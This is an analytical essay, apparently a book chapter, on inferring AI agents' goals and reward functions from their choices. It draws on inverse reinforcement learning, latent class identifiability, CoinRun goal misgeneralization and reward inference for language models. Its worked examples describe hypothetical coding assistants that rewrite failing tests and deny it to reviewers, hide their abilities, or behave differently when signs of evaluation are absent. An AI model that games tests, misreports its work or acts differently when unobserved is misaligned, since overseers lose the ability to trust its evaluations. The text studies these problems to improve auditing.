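Economists often narrow the possible reward functions by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each situation. If the reward for moving is 0, b and d are 0 in the two equations for Boltzmann choice. The second equation then gives c = 2 and the first gives a = 1, which are the first agent's rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which Lee and colleagues assume that the reward is zero once someone stops reading. That is plausible, but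 researchers can't confirm it from the data. A researcher who assumed that the second agent's reward for moving is 0 would also get 1, 0, 2 and 0. Those rewards would fit the agent's choices perfectly, but the researcher would wrongly predict that it stays in A when the discount falls to 0.4.

If the reward is known, an agent's choices can also reveal its planner. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so Anderson and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat and Rust discuss, took winning as the reward and used players' serve directions to infer their beliefs about which serves would succeed. Researchers could do something similar with AI systems by training reference systems on a known reward and observing how they pursue it. The researchers would have to assume that the reference systems adopted that reward and that the system under study plans the same way.

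Evidence about ability can help too. A coding assistant that leaves a fault unrepaired may be unable to repair it or may prefer not to. If it repairs similar faults whenever a user offers a strong enough reason, inability is an unlikely explanation, unless the unrepaired fault is harder for the assistant in some way the researcher has missed. If it never repairs similar faults, both explanations remain possible, because an assistant that hides its ability would produce the same record.

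## Goal classes in sequences of decisions

When an agent acts on its own, its first choice helps determine where it makes its second, so the steps of a run are unlike survey questions, which a researcher sets. Take the first agent from the example with places A and B, which moves from A with probability 0.69 and leaves B with probability 0.02. A researcher starts 1,000 copies in A, lets each take two steps, and records "move" or "stay" for each step. About 15 copies move twice, compared with the 158 we would expect if the two choices were unrelated, because a copy that moves first makes its second choice in B, where it almost always stays. Local independence fails, and a latent class model would need at least two classes to explain the table, although every copy has the same goal and policy.

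### Conditioning on the state

The remedy is to compare choices that agents make in the same state, not at the same step. A *state* here means everything about the current situation that affects what the agent does or what happens next, and a *trajectory* is the whole record of states and actions. If the goal stays fixed and the policy depends only on the current state, the probability of a trajectory for a member of class c is

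P(trajectory | c) = P(s₁) × π_c(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π_c(a₂ | s₂) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

where π_c(a₁ | s₁) is the probability that members of class c take action a₁ in state s₁, and T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) is the probability that this action leads to state s₂. The T terms describe the environment and don't depend on the goal. Neither does P(s₁), if the researcher picks the starting state without regard to class.

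The careful and hasty coding assistants described earlier rewrite a failing test with probabilities 0.09 and 0.67. If an assistant rewrites the test, a reviewer asks with probability 0.3 whether any tests have changed. When asked, careful assistants admit the change with probability 0.95 and hasty ones with probability 0.4. The probability that an assistant rewrites the test, is asked and denies the change is therefore 0.09 × 0.3 × 0.05 for a careful assistant and 0.67 × 0.3 × 0.6 for a hasty one. The 0.3 cancels in the ratio, and this record is about 89 times as probable for a hasty assistant as for a careful one.

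The T terms are the same for every class, so an analyst can estimate them from the pooled runs and divide them out:

P(trajectory) / (P(s₁) × all the T terms) = Σ share(c) × π_c(a₁ | s₁) × π_c(a₂ | s₂) × …

This is the accounting equation again, with states in place of questions.

The equation depends on a good description of the state. This is hard to give for a language model because its next action can depend on everything in the conversation. If the state is the whole conversation, hardly any state occurs twice. A shorter description, such as "a test is failing", may leave out something that matters. For example, an assistant might try to repair a fault twice and rewrite the test only on the third attempt. Under that description, runs with and without earlier failures would look like two classes.

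### Choices that nobody sees

Even when the state is described perfectly, the agent's policy determines which states appear in the data. Among 1,000 assistants, half careful and half hasty, about 14 careful and 100 hasty ones would face the reviewer's question, so 88 per cent of the assistants in that state would be hasty. Of the assistants in that state, 47 per cent would admit the change, compared with 68 per cent of all assistants if the reviewer questioned everyone about a rewritten test.

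An analyst who models whole trajectories can correct for this selection, but not for missing data. With 14 observations, the estimate of the careful class's honesty has a standard error of about six percentage points, even if the analyst knows who is careful. If careful assistants never rewrote tests, their probability of admitting a rewrite could be anything between 0 and 1 without changing any predicted frequency.

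A reward function can fill such gaps. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent that crosses a small grid without entering any puddles. Its path is one of many equally short ones, so it may have missed the puddles by chance. The paper's method still infers that the agent dislikes puddles, because a low score for puddles makes the observed path more probable. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on a single path and on the assumption of Boltzmann choice.

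With an AI system, the researcher can start a run in the missing state by supplying a record in which the test has already changed. This shows how a careful assistant answers the question, unless reading a hasty assistant's record brings out a different persona.

### How long a sequence has to be

Economists have the same problem when they study repeated decisions by people whose hidden types differ. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, show that three periods of data can be enough to identify the types in a simple case. The transitions between observed conditions must be the same for every type, the conditions must take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must respond to changes in them in sufficiently different ways.

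Three yes-or-no items normally identify only two classes, but varying the conditions can make it possible to identify more. Suppose each assistant faces three failing tests, and the researcher randomly sets one of three deadlines for each one. If we treat the deadline and the decision whether to rewrite as a single answer, each item has six possible answers instead of two. Its Kruskal rank can then reach 3, which satisfies Kruskal's condition for three classes. If the deadline had no effect on anyone, the rank would still be 2.

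Kasahara and Shimotsu also allow the previous choice to affect the next one directly, as long as the rules stay constant over time and only the latest period matters. They then need six periods. Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, explain why by considering only the sequences that are in the same state x at steps 1, 3 and 5. Within a class, step 2 then doesn't help predict steps 4 and 6, because the process has returned to x in between. Steps 2, 4 and 6 therefore act as three locally independent items.

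This argument can require a lot of data. If the first agent starts in A, it is back in A at both step 3 and step 5 in only about one sequence in 80.

Higgins and Jochmans also find a gap in the argument. It handles one state at a time, and the class labels are arbitrary each time. An analyst could therefore learn that one class often rewrites failing tests and that one class often lies to reviewers, without learning whether they are the same class, which matters a great deal to a developer.

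To match the labels, Higgins and Jochmans use sequences that pass from one state to another, which the earlier argument ignores. They prove that four consecutive observations are enough under three conditions, which are roughly:

- The classes' probabilities for the next step are linearly independent, whatever the current state.
- For every state, any two classes differ in how likely they are to return to it by some route.
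- There is one state that connects to each of the others by a path that every class sometimes takes.

The third condition fails if agents in different classes stay in separate parts of the environment. If there are k possible observations at each step, four observations can identify at most k classes, and six can identify up to k².

Higgins and Jochmans simulated samples of 500 respondents, each with four yes-or-no answers. The first class, with a share of 0.4, usually switched answers, and the second usually repeated its last answer. Over 10,000 samples, the estimate of the first class's share had a standard deviation of 0.068. The order of the answers separates the classes, while simple totals would hardly do so, because members of the first class give one of the two answers 53 per cent of the time and members of the second give it 40 per cent of the time.

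These results determine what each class does in each state. They leave the reward function behind those probabilities as open as it was before.

### When the goal changes during a run

A *hidden Markov model* allows the class to change. At each step, the agent has one of r hidden goals, and both its choice and its next goal depend only on its current goal.

Suppose that an assistant faces one failing test after another and switches between its careful and hasty characters with probability p after each test. The covariance between two decisions to rewrite that are n tests apart is

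¼ × 0.58² × (1 − 2p)ⁿ

where 0.58 is the difference between the two rewriting rates. If the character never changes, the covariance is 0.084 at any distance. If p is 0.1, it is 0.067 for neighbouring tests, 0.028 for tests five apart and 0.009 for tests ten apart. A link that fades with distance is therefore evidence of a changing character. When p is 0.5, the covariance is zero, just as it is when the researcher presents each test in a new conversation.

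Allman and colleagues apply Kruskal's theorem to this model. They focus on the hidden goal in the middle of a sequence. Once we know that goal, the earlier choices, the middle choice and the later choices are independent, so the three groups act as three items. For r goals and κ options, 2k + 1 consecutive choices are generically enough if

(k + κ − 1)! / (k! × (κ − 1)!) ≥ r

The left side is the number of different tallies that k choices among κ options can produce. With two options it equals k + 1, so 2r − 1 choices are enough. More options reduce the number:

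| Hidden goals | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 19 | 7 | 5 |

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows r and that the proportion of time spent on each goal is stable. A single long run can then replace a population, because an agent that keeps switching eventually shows all its goals. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose choices change its situation. Higgins and Jochmans describe a model by Hu and Shum (2012) that allows both hidden types and observed states to change. That model also needs four observations, but it requires as many observable values as types, and the analyst must know how to rank the types in every state.

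Goals may also change for reasons that build up over time. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that heads for one corner of a grid and sometimes gives up and returns to the opposite corner. Each barrier it meets raises its chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. The current position doesn't show how many barriers the agent has met, so a simple Markov chain over goals is wrong. Their method, which uses a recurrent neural network to summarise the history, had a somewhat lower error than a Markov method for the second goal (5.60 against 6.12). For the first goal the errors were 2.40 and 2.51, but a method that fitted only one reward function had a lower error than both, at 2.06.

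### Learning several reward functions at once

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that each trajectory has one fixed goal and that a reward function is a weighted sum of known features. Their EM algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose the number of reward functions, K, and give each one random weights and a random share.
2. For each trajectory, multiply the probabilities of its actions under each reward function's Boltzmann policy, then multiply by the share. Rescale the K results so that they add up to 1. They are the trajectory's probabilities of belonging to each class.
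3. Set each share to the average of these probabilities. Refit each reward function to all the trajectories, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging to that class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Multiplying the probabilities in step 2 makes long trajectories very informative. If each action has a probability of 0.5 under one reward function and 0.4 under another, six actions favour the first by 3.8 to 1, and 60 actions favour it by about 650,000 to 1. The multiplication also compounds small errors, so the algorithm can assign a high probability to the wrong reward function if both policies are slightly inaccurate or successive actions depend on something missing from the state.

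In one experiment, the algorithm received 12 trajectories across a five-by-five grid with puddles. Five came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from an expert who ignored them. After one round, it assigned a clear example of each kind to the right expert. It gave a third path, which came from the expert who ignored puddles, a 0.3 probability of coming from the expert who avoided them. Such a path fits both goals, and more computation can't remove the ambiguity. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) treats demonstrations that several goals share as a separate problem.

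Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set the number of classes, K, to 5, although there were only two experts. The algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies, which the researchers could recognise because they knew the experts. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids fixing K by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of classes grow to fit the data, though the analyst still has to choose that prior.

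Choosing the wrong number of classes, K, can cause worse problems than duplicate classes. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tested an existing method, Ess-InfoGAIL, on simulated robots. They scored how well its classes matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. For a hopping robot with three kinds of behaviour, the score was 1.00 when K was 3, 0.58 when K was 6 and 0.42 when K was 12. For an arm that pushes objects in six ways, the scores for the same values of K were 0.74, 0.90 and 0.62.

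Their own method first groups trajectories by similarity, without a preset number of groups, and then learns a reward function for each group. It matched the true classes perfectly on both robots. But when an arm had to reach for targets with six different goals, the method found 12 groups, two for each goal, because the arm could reach with its elbow bent either way and the true rewards depended only on the position of the fingertip. In the earlier example, by contrast, two goals shared one behavioural class.

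The reward functions for these groups treated the elbow position as part of the goal. Their average distance from the true reward was 0.71, where 0 is a perfect match. When Mone and colleagues combined the two functions for each goal by taking the higher reward, the distance fell to 0.54. Ess-InfoGAIL's distance was 0.62 with K set to 6. In principle, a single policy could produce both groups, since the elbow's angle is part of the state and later movements follow from it. A safety researcher who finds two classes of assistant should therefore check whether they have different goals or reach the same goal by different routes.

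Better predictions don't establish how many goals an agent has either. Sheng and colleagues fitted one to six reward functions to the mouse data and to recordings of people operating a robot arm. The table gives the log-likelihood on held-out data, where values closer to zero are better.

| Reward functions | Mice in the maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
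| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The mouse analysis uses three goal classes, partly because the maze had two obvious destinations and partly to allow comparison with earlier work. The robot arm analysis uses four because additional classes captured brief adjustments of the gripper that had no clear meaning.

Some of the improvement may come from the method itself. The network that assigns a goal to each step in the maze receives the mouse's move at that step as an input. If the held-out scores use the same network, it can select whichever reward function favours that move. With four possible moves and four reward functions that each favour a different one, the score could be nearly perfect even if the mice had no goals.

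A single goal could also explain the behavior attributed to three. The maze supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that wanted only water, and remembered its last drink, might leave the port and wander until more was available. If the state records the mouse's location but not the time since its last drink, leaving the port would look like a change of goal.

Most of these methods also need a short list of possible states. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), EM methods for inferring several intentions mostly can't handle large continuous state spaces, and one application to students' behaviour used just 17 discrete features. A coding assistant's state includes its files and conversation, which are far more complicated than 17 discrete features.

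### Long runs or separate tests

A researcher who can observe only ten choices per agent can record one run of ten steps or place the agent in ten chosen states. In a ten-step run that starts in A, the first agent makes an average of 1.7 choices in A and 8.3 in B. Separate tests could record five choices in each state, which would give about three times as much evidence about how the agent chooses in A. Separate tests are better when the informative states are rare or when agents in one class avoid them.

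Long runs are better than tests in new conversations when the order of choices matters. They separate agents that alternate from agents that repeat themselves, and they can reveal a goal that changes halfway through a task, which the other tests would miss. They also show which states each class reaches on its own. A researcher can use both methods by first letting the agents run freely, then starting several copies from the states that few of them reached.

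## Choosing test environments, and goals that agree in all of them

A survey analyst usually works with data that someone else collected, but a researcher testing an AI system can choose the starting states, the available actions, and where each action leads. When several reward functions fit everything an agent has done, more data of the same kind can't remove the ambiguity. The researcher can instead look for an environment where the best action depends on which reward function is correct, and watch what the agent does there.

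### Environments that divide the candidates

Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever that adds no steps. Both explanations predict the same paths until the researcher moves the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the discount is 0.8 and no other square has a reward, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of the reward at x.

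Their most powerful method assumes that the researcher can build any environment from a fixed set of states. It has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The researcher arranges the states in pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and another moves it to the partner state. An agent that stays reveals that its current state is at least as good as the partner. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.
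2. Place the other states between them. In each remaining state, the agent can stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Its choice shows whether the state is worth more or less than the gamble. The researcher then adjusts α for that state, halving the range of possible values each time.

With 100 states, about 20 environments are enough to estimate every reward to within 1 per cent of the range between the lowest and the highest. Doubling the number of states requires only two more environments.

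Few researchers can rearrange an environment this freely, so Amin and Singh also consider choosing from a fixed list of environments. Their *greedy* method keeps track of the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour so far. For each environment on the list, it calculates how much of this set the agent's behaviour would rule out in the least informative case, then picks the environment where that amount is largest. An environment scores well if the remaining reward functions disagree about what to do there.

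With enough environments, the greedy method is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best possible strategy for choosing n environments. After n × ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the volume of the original set of reward functions, it rules out at least as much volume as the best strategy can guarantee with n, minus ε. If ε is 0.1 per cent of V, this takes about 7n environments.

Amin and Singh tested an approximate version on a grid of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, it was 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The greedy method reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

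These results assume that the agent never makes mistakes, that its reward function is the same in every environment and depends only on the state, and that the researcher knows how each environment works. Even then, the agent's choices don't determine the scale or zero point of its rewards, or rule out that it is indifferent to everything. Amin and Singh don't count a wrong answer about an indifferent agent as a failure, because such an agent may happen to behave exactly like one with a goal.

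### When two environments are enough

If an agent makes Boltzmann mistakes, fewer environments can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the variant of Boltzmann choice in which an agent accounts for its own future randomness, and assume that the researcher knows how random the agent is. They prove that one environment then determines the reward except for one free number per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general state and action sets, and notes that the reward also cannot be determined where the agent never goes.

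Cao and colleagues then prove that a second environment can remove all of this freedom except a constant added to every reward. The earlier agent that moves between places A and B shows how, even with the simpler form of Boltzmann choice. At a discount of 0.9, its choices gave two equations for its payments, where a and c are for staying in A and B, b is for moving to B and d is for moving to A:

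0.1b + 0.9c − a = 0.8 and 1.9c − 0.9b − d = 3.8

At a discount of 0.4, the agent stays in A 58 per cent of the time and in B 94 per cent of the time, which gives two more:

5a − 3b − 2c = 1 and 5c − 3d − 2a = 8

The only solutions are the true payments of 1, 0, 2 and 0, and versions with the same amount added to all four. The payments of 1, 9, 1 and −10 that fit the first pair of equations don't fit the second. A tester could change a system's effective discount by changing the chance that its task ends after each step, as long as the system knows that chance.

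The method fails if the two environments are too similar. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this failure in terms of potential shaping. The reward is not identifiable if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how to check a pair of environments for this problem from their transition probabilities, before collecting any data. Two environments on a grid of 100 squares passed the check even though they differed only in how often the agent slipped to a neighbouring square.

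Some preferences stay hidden in every environment. Suppose a coding assistant likes days when the company's servers are quiet, but nothing it does affects the traffic, so this preference can't change any of its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable like server traffic, which changes independently of everything else, no number of environments can identify the whole reward function. The preference would start to affect the assistant's choices if the developer later let it manage the servers.

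A researcher may be able to predict an agent's behaviour without identifying its reward function. Rolland and colleagues prove that such predictions are safe for a new environment exactly when observing the agent there would not narrow the possible rewards any further. In a grid where wind pushed the agent around, observing it under four wind patterns was enough to predict its behaviour under any other pattern, although its reward function remained ambiguous. To use this result, a tester has to know how the deployment environment works.

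In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a teacher who knows the reward and wants a learner to infer it. They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. In their experiments, when the teacher chose environments and feedback greedily, the learner had little or no loss in new layouts. Random feedback led to larger losses, even though there was as much of it and it came from slightly more environments. In mazes with lava, for example, two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so comparing them revealed little about the most important part of the reward. A tester who doesn't know the reward has a harder task, but random situations can miss what matters for the same reason.

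### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was for reaching the coin. At least three goals lead to the same behaviour on these levels, but other levels separate them:

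| Level | Goal: get the coin | Goal: reach the end wall | Goal: move right | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Usually ran to the end |
| End wall that lets the agent through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall | Went through the wall |

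Moving the coin gave evidence against the intended goal but didn't distinguish between the other two goals. Changing the wall did distinguish between them, because the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

The choice of measurement matters as well as the choice of environment. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in its way, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was trying to get the coin. With so many levels, chance can't explain the gap of 3.6 percentage points, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Levels where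 the coin is off the direct route are more informative. In one, the coin was in view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

A little variety in training can change what an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when its position was random in 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of each level learned to find coins anywhere. Variety helped less in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues placed the target at random within a region in one corner. The agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

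### Why training can make exceptions common

On levels with the coin at the end, agents that seek the coin and agents that move right have the same profile, so they form one hidden class. Generic identifiability excludes such ties, which would be reasonable if profiles were drawn roughly at random.

Training makes ties much more likely because it rewards behaviour. If an agent's goal leads it to a choice that loses reward, further training will tend to change that choice. Training therefore tends to remove differences between goals that affect choices in the training environments, and to leave the ones that don't. If a developer also retrains the system whenever it fails a test, this tends to remove the differences that show up in the test too, so the test becomes less useful for telling goals apart.

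Two trained agents probably never have exactly the same probabilities, as a defender of generic identifiability could point out, but near-ties take enormous samples to detect. If one class of assistants rewrites each of two failing tests with probability 0.51, and an equally large class does so with probability 0.49, it takes about 25 million assistants for the covariance between the choices to reach two standard errors. With probabilities of 0.67 and 0.09, it takes about 30. A researcher who can repeat each test thousands of times per assistant will notice small differences sooner, but those differences may have nothing to do with goals. In CoinRun, for instance, agents could differ in how well they avoid monsters.

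A stronger reply is that training also favours some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In one of their games, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. In another game, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The general pattern in each experiment was the same across several random seeds.

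If training nearly always produces the same goal, there may be no mixture of goals to separate. A researcher who knows which goal that is can expect to find it in a new agent, so ties between profiles are less of a problem. But the researcher can't learn which goal it is from environments in which the goals agree. Suppose that 10 per cent of training runs produce an agent that seeks the coin. After watching an agent play a million levels with the coin at the end, the researcher should still give it a 10 per cent chance of seeking the coin, because every choice was equally likely under both goals.

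The 10 per cent figure would have to come from other agents with the same training, tested on levels that do separate the goals. Such tests don't always reveal one dominant goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines. In CoinRun, training favoured a goal the researchers had not intended.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

All of these methods assume that an agent has the same goal in a test as in real use. Survey researchers make a similar assumption, called *measurement invariance*: members of a class give each answer with the same probability wherever the survey takes place. If this assumption is false, a change in how a class behaves can look like a change in the size of the classes. Suppose half of a company's assistants are careful and half are hasty. During evaluation, the careful ones rewrite a failing test with probability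 0.09 and the hasty ones with probability 0.67. In real use, the probability for the hasty ones rises to 0.9, which raises the overall rate from 38 to 49.5 per cent. An analyst who assumes fixed profiles would conclude that 70 per cent of the assistants are now hasty.

This requirement is too strict for goals in one respect. An agent that wants the coin should act differently when the coin moves, so its choices can change across environments, but its reward function and the rule that turns rewards into choices must stay the same. Researchers can partly check this. The four equations for the agent in places A and B can determine only three quantities, because a constant always remains undetermined, so one equation is left over as a test. If the agent had a different reward function at each discount, the equations would usually have no common solution. But this check covers only the environments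 in which the researcher observed the agent.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines systems whose behaviour may depend on signs that they are being evaluated. The paper's theorem compares hypotheses, each of which describes how a system would behave in every situation. It makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
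- Some of the possible hypotheses describe systems that respond to signs of evaluation.
- Two different hypotheses predict the same behaviour in all the evaluated situations but different behaviour elsewhere.

By the theorem, no test based only on behaviour in those situations can show which of the two hypotheses is true. Repeating the evaluation doesn't help. The proof also requires the two hypotheses to agree for every sign that can appear during the evaluation.

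The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the theorem matters only for systems where such a pair of hypotheses is plausible. Santos-Grueiro shows that a language model can behave well when there are explicit signs of evaluation and less well without them. The system may have learned good behaviour only for prompts that look like evaluation prompts, much as the CoinRun agent learned to reach coins only at the end of a level. This doesn't require it to understand that it is in a test or intend to deceive anyone. A tester who can't remove the signs of evaluation has the same problem as one who can't move the coin. Amin and Singh's greedy method wouldn't help, because it can only choose from the environments available.

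Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between evaluation and real use:

largest difference in the probability of any behaviour ≤ √(2 × I)

Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between what the system observes and whether it is being evaluated, assuming that evaluation and real use are equally likely. Suppose the system has only one clue to which case it is in, and the clue is right 55 per cent of the time. The limit is then about 10 percentage points, so an assistant that rewrites 5 per cent of failing tests under evaluation could rewrite at most about 15 per cent in real use. If the clue is right 75 per cent of the time, the limit is about 51 points, and if it is always right, there is no limit. Ordinary differences between test tasks and real tasks also count as clues, so I is hard to measure for a language model.

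Even a tiny difference between test environments and real use can matter in a widely used system. Suppose a sign appears in one real run in 1,000 but never in the test environments. An assistant that rewrites tests only when it sees that sign will do so about 1,000 times in a million real runs, and researchers will never see it happen in the test environments. They can reduce this risk by starting test runs from copies of real conversations, which contain many of the same signs as real use. For situations they can't reproduce, they need other kinds of evidence, possibly from inside the model.

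## What has been recovered from language models' choices

Several research groups have tried to infer a language model's objective from the text it writes. In most of their experiments, the researchers first trained the model on a reward they chose, so they could compare the inferred reward with the real one. They also knew which model wrote each text, so the experiments test whether a reward function can be inferred from known behaviour, but not whether hidden classes can be found.

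### Inferring a reward from pairs of texts

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to avoid toxic language. They trained a copy of a baseline model by reinforcement learning, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave both models the same prompts and collected one short continuation from each. Most of the models had 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and the largest had 8 billion.

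The method treats each pair of continuations as a choice that the detoxified model's text wins. It describes a text by a list of features, which come from a language model's internal representation of the text, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

P(detoxified model's text wins) = σ(α × (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

where each w is an unknown weight, each d is the difference between the two texts on one feature, and α is a fixed constant.

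Neither model actually made this choice, since each wrote its own text without seeing the other's. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, give a better justification for a similar formula. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its baseline during training. If training finds the best policy under that penalty, then

P(text from trained model) ∝ P(text from baseline) × exp(reward / λ)

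where λ is the strength of the penalty. The reward is therefore λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. Inferring it amounts to learning which of the two models is more likely to have written a text. But any goal that both models share cancels out of the ratio. If the baseline already tended to flatter users and detoxification didn't change that, the inferred reward would contain no trace of flattery.

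Bou and colleagues wanted to know how many different rewards fit the data, so they estimated a posterior distribution over the weights instead of a single best set. They began with a prior centred on zero and split the pairs into five rounds, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next. Their measure of the remaining uncertainty, the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, fell in every round, which means that the volume of plausible weights shrank each time.

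| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the detoxified model's text gets the higher reward | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Chance that a non-toxic text gets a higher reward than a toxic one | 83% | 92% |
| Final log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 |

In a second task, where the true reward was for helpfulness, the inferred rewards ranked about 73 per cent of pairs correctly for both models.

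Finally, Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline model using the average inferred weights as a reward. With weights from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With weights from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier.

### When a shrinking posterior is misleading

The falling log-determinant doesn't show that the reward is becoming identifiable, although Bou and colleagues interpret it as direct evidence of this. Suppose, for example, that a reward depends on two features, insults and swearing, which always rise and fall together in the data. Before seeing any data, we treat their weights as independent, each with a variance of 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the likelihood is Gaussian and adds 99 to every entry of the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance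 matrix), so that the diagonal entries become 100 and the other two become 99. Inverting this matrix gives each weight a variance of 100/199, or about 0.50, and the two weights a covariance of −99/199.

The Alignment Auditor uses a *mean-field* approximation, which ignores correlations between weights. In this example, the approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/100, which is the variance it would have if we already knew the other weight.

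| | Before the data | Exact posterior | Posterior ignoring correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the sum of the weights | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Variance of the difference between the weights | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Log-determinant | 0 | −5.3 | −9.2 |

The data determine the sum of the weights precisely but give no information about their difference, and the approximation hides this ambiguity. If the weights add up to −2, the reward might penalise insults and swearing equally, or penalise only swearing and allow polite insults.

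Even the exact log-determinant can mislead, because it measures a volume, which can shrink when only one dimension does. With 100 times as much data of the same kind, the exact log-determinant would fall to −9.9, but the variance of each weight would still be 0.50. Adding to the original data an equal amount in which insults and swearing moved in opposite directions would reduce the variance of each weight to 0.005.

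These figures show that the Auditor's log-determinant can't establish identification. They don't measure the Auditor's error, because the features in the real experiments are unlikely to be perfectly correlated and the Bradley–Terry likelihood isn't Gaussian. Bou and colleagues also compared inference in one round with inference in five, and found similar accuracy but log-determinants of −196 and −897 respectively. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts, so if both versions used all the pairs, the gap must come from the approximation or the fitting. If the single round used fewer pairs, some of the gap reflects the amount of data.

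The comparison between model sizes has a similar problem. Llama-3.1-8B represents text with 4,096 numbers and Llama-3.2-1B with 2,048. If each number is a feature, the typical variance per weight is about 0.73 for the larger model and 0.65 for the smaller one. The larger model's weights would then be slightly less certain, although Bou and colleagues suggest that its lower log-determinant shows a more identifiable reward.

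The variance of the inferred reward helped to detect unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, this variance was higher for a text from a marked prompt than for one from a clean prompt about 87 per cent of the time. A toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance. But the approximation could still miss the inputs that matter most for identification. In the example, suppose one text scores 1 on both features and another, a polite insult, scores 1 on insults and −1 on swearing. The exact variance of the reward is 0.01 for the first text and 2 for the second, but the approximation gives 0.02 for both, so an auditor would get no warning that the reward for the polite insult is almost unknown.

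The accuracy figures and the retraining experiment don't have this weakness, because they depend on the average weights, not the variances. They show that a weighted sum of text features can predict which model wrote a text and can be used to train another model to behave similarly. An analyst could estimate the full covariance matrix to find out which weights the data don't determine. With 2,048 features, the matrix has about 4 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

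### Good retraining with the wrong reward

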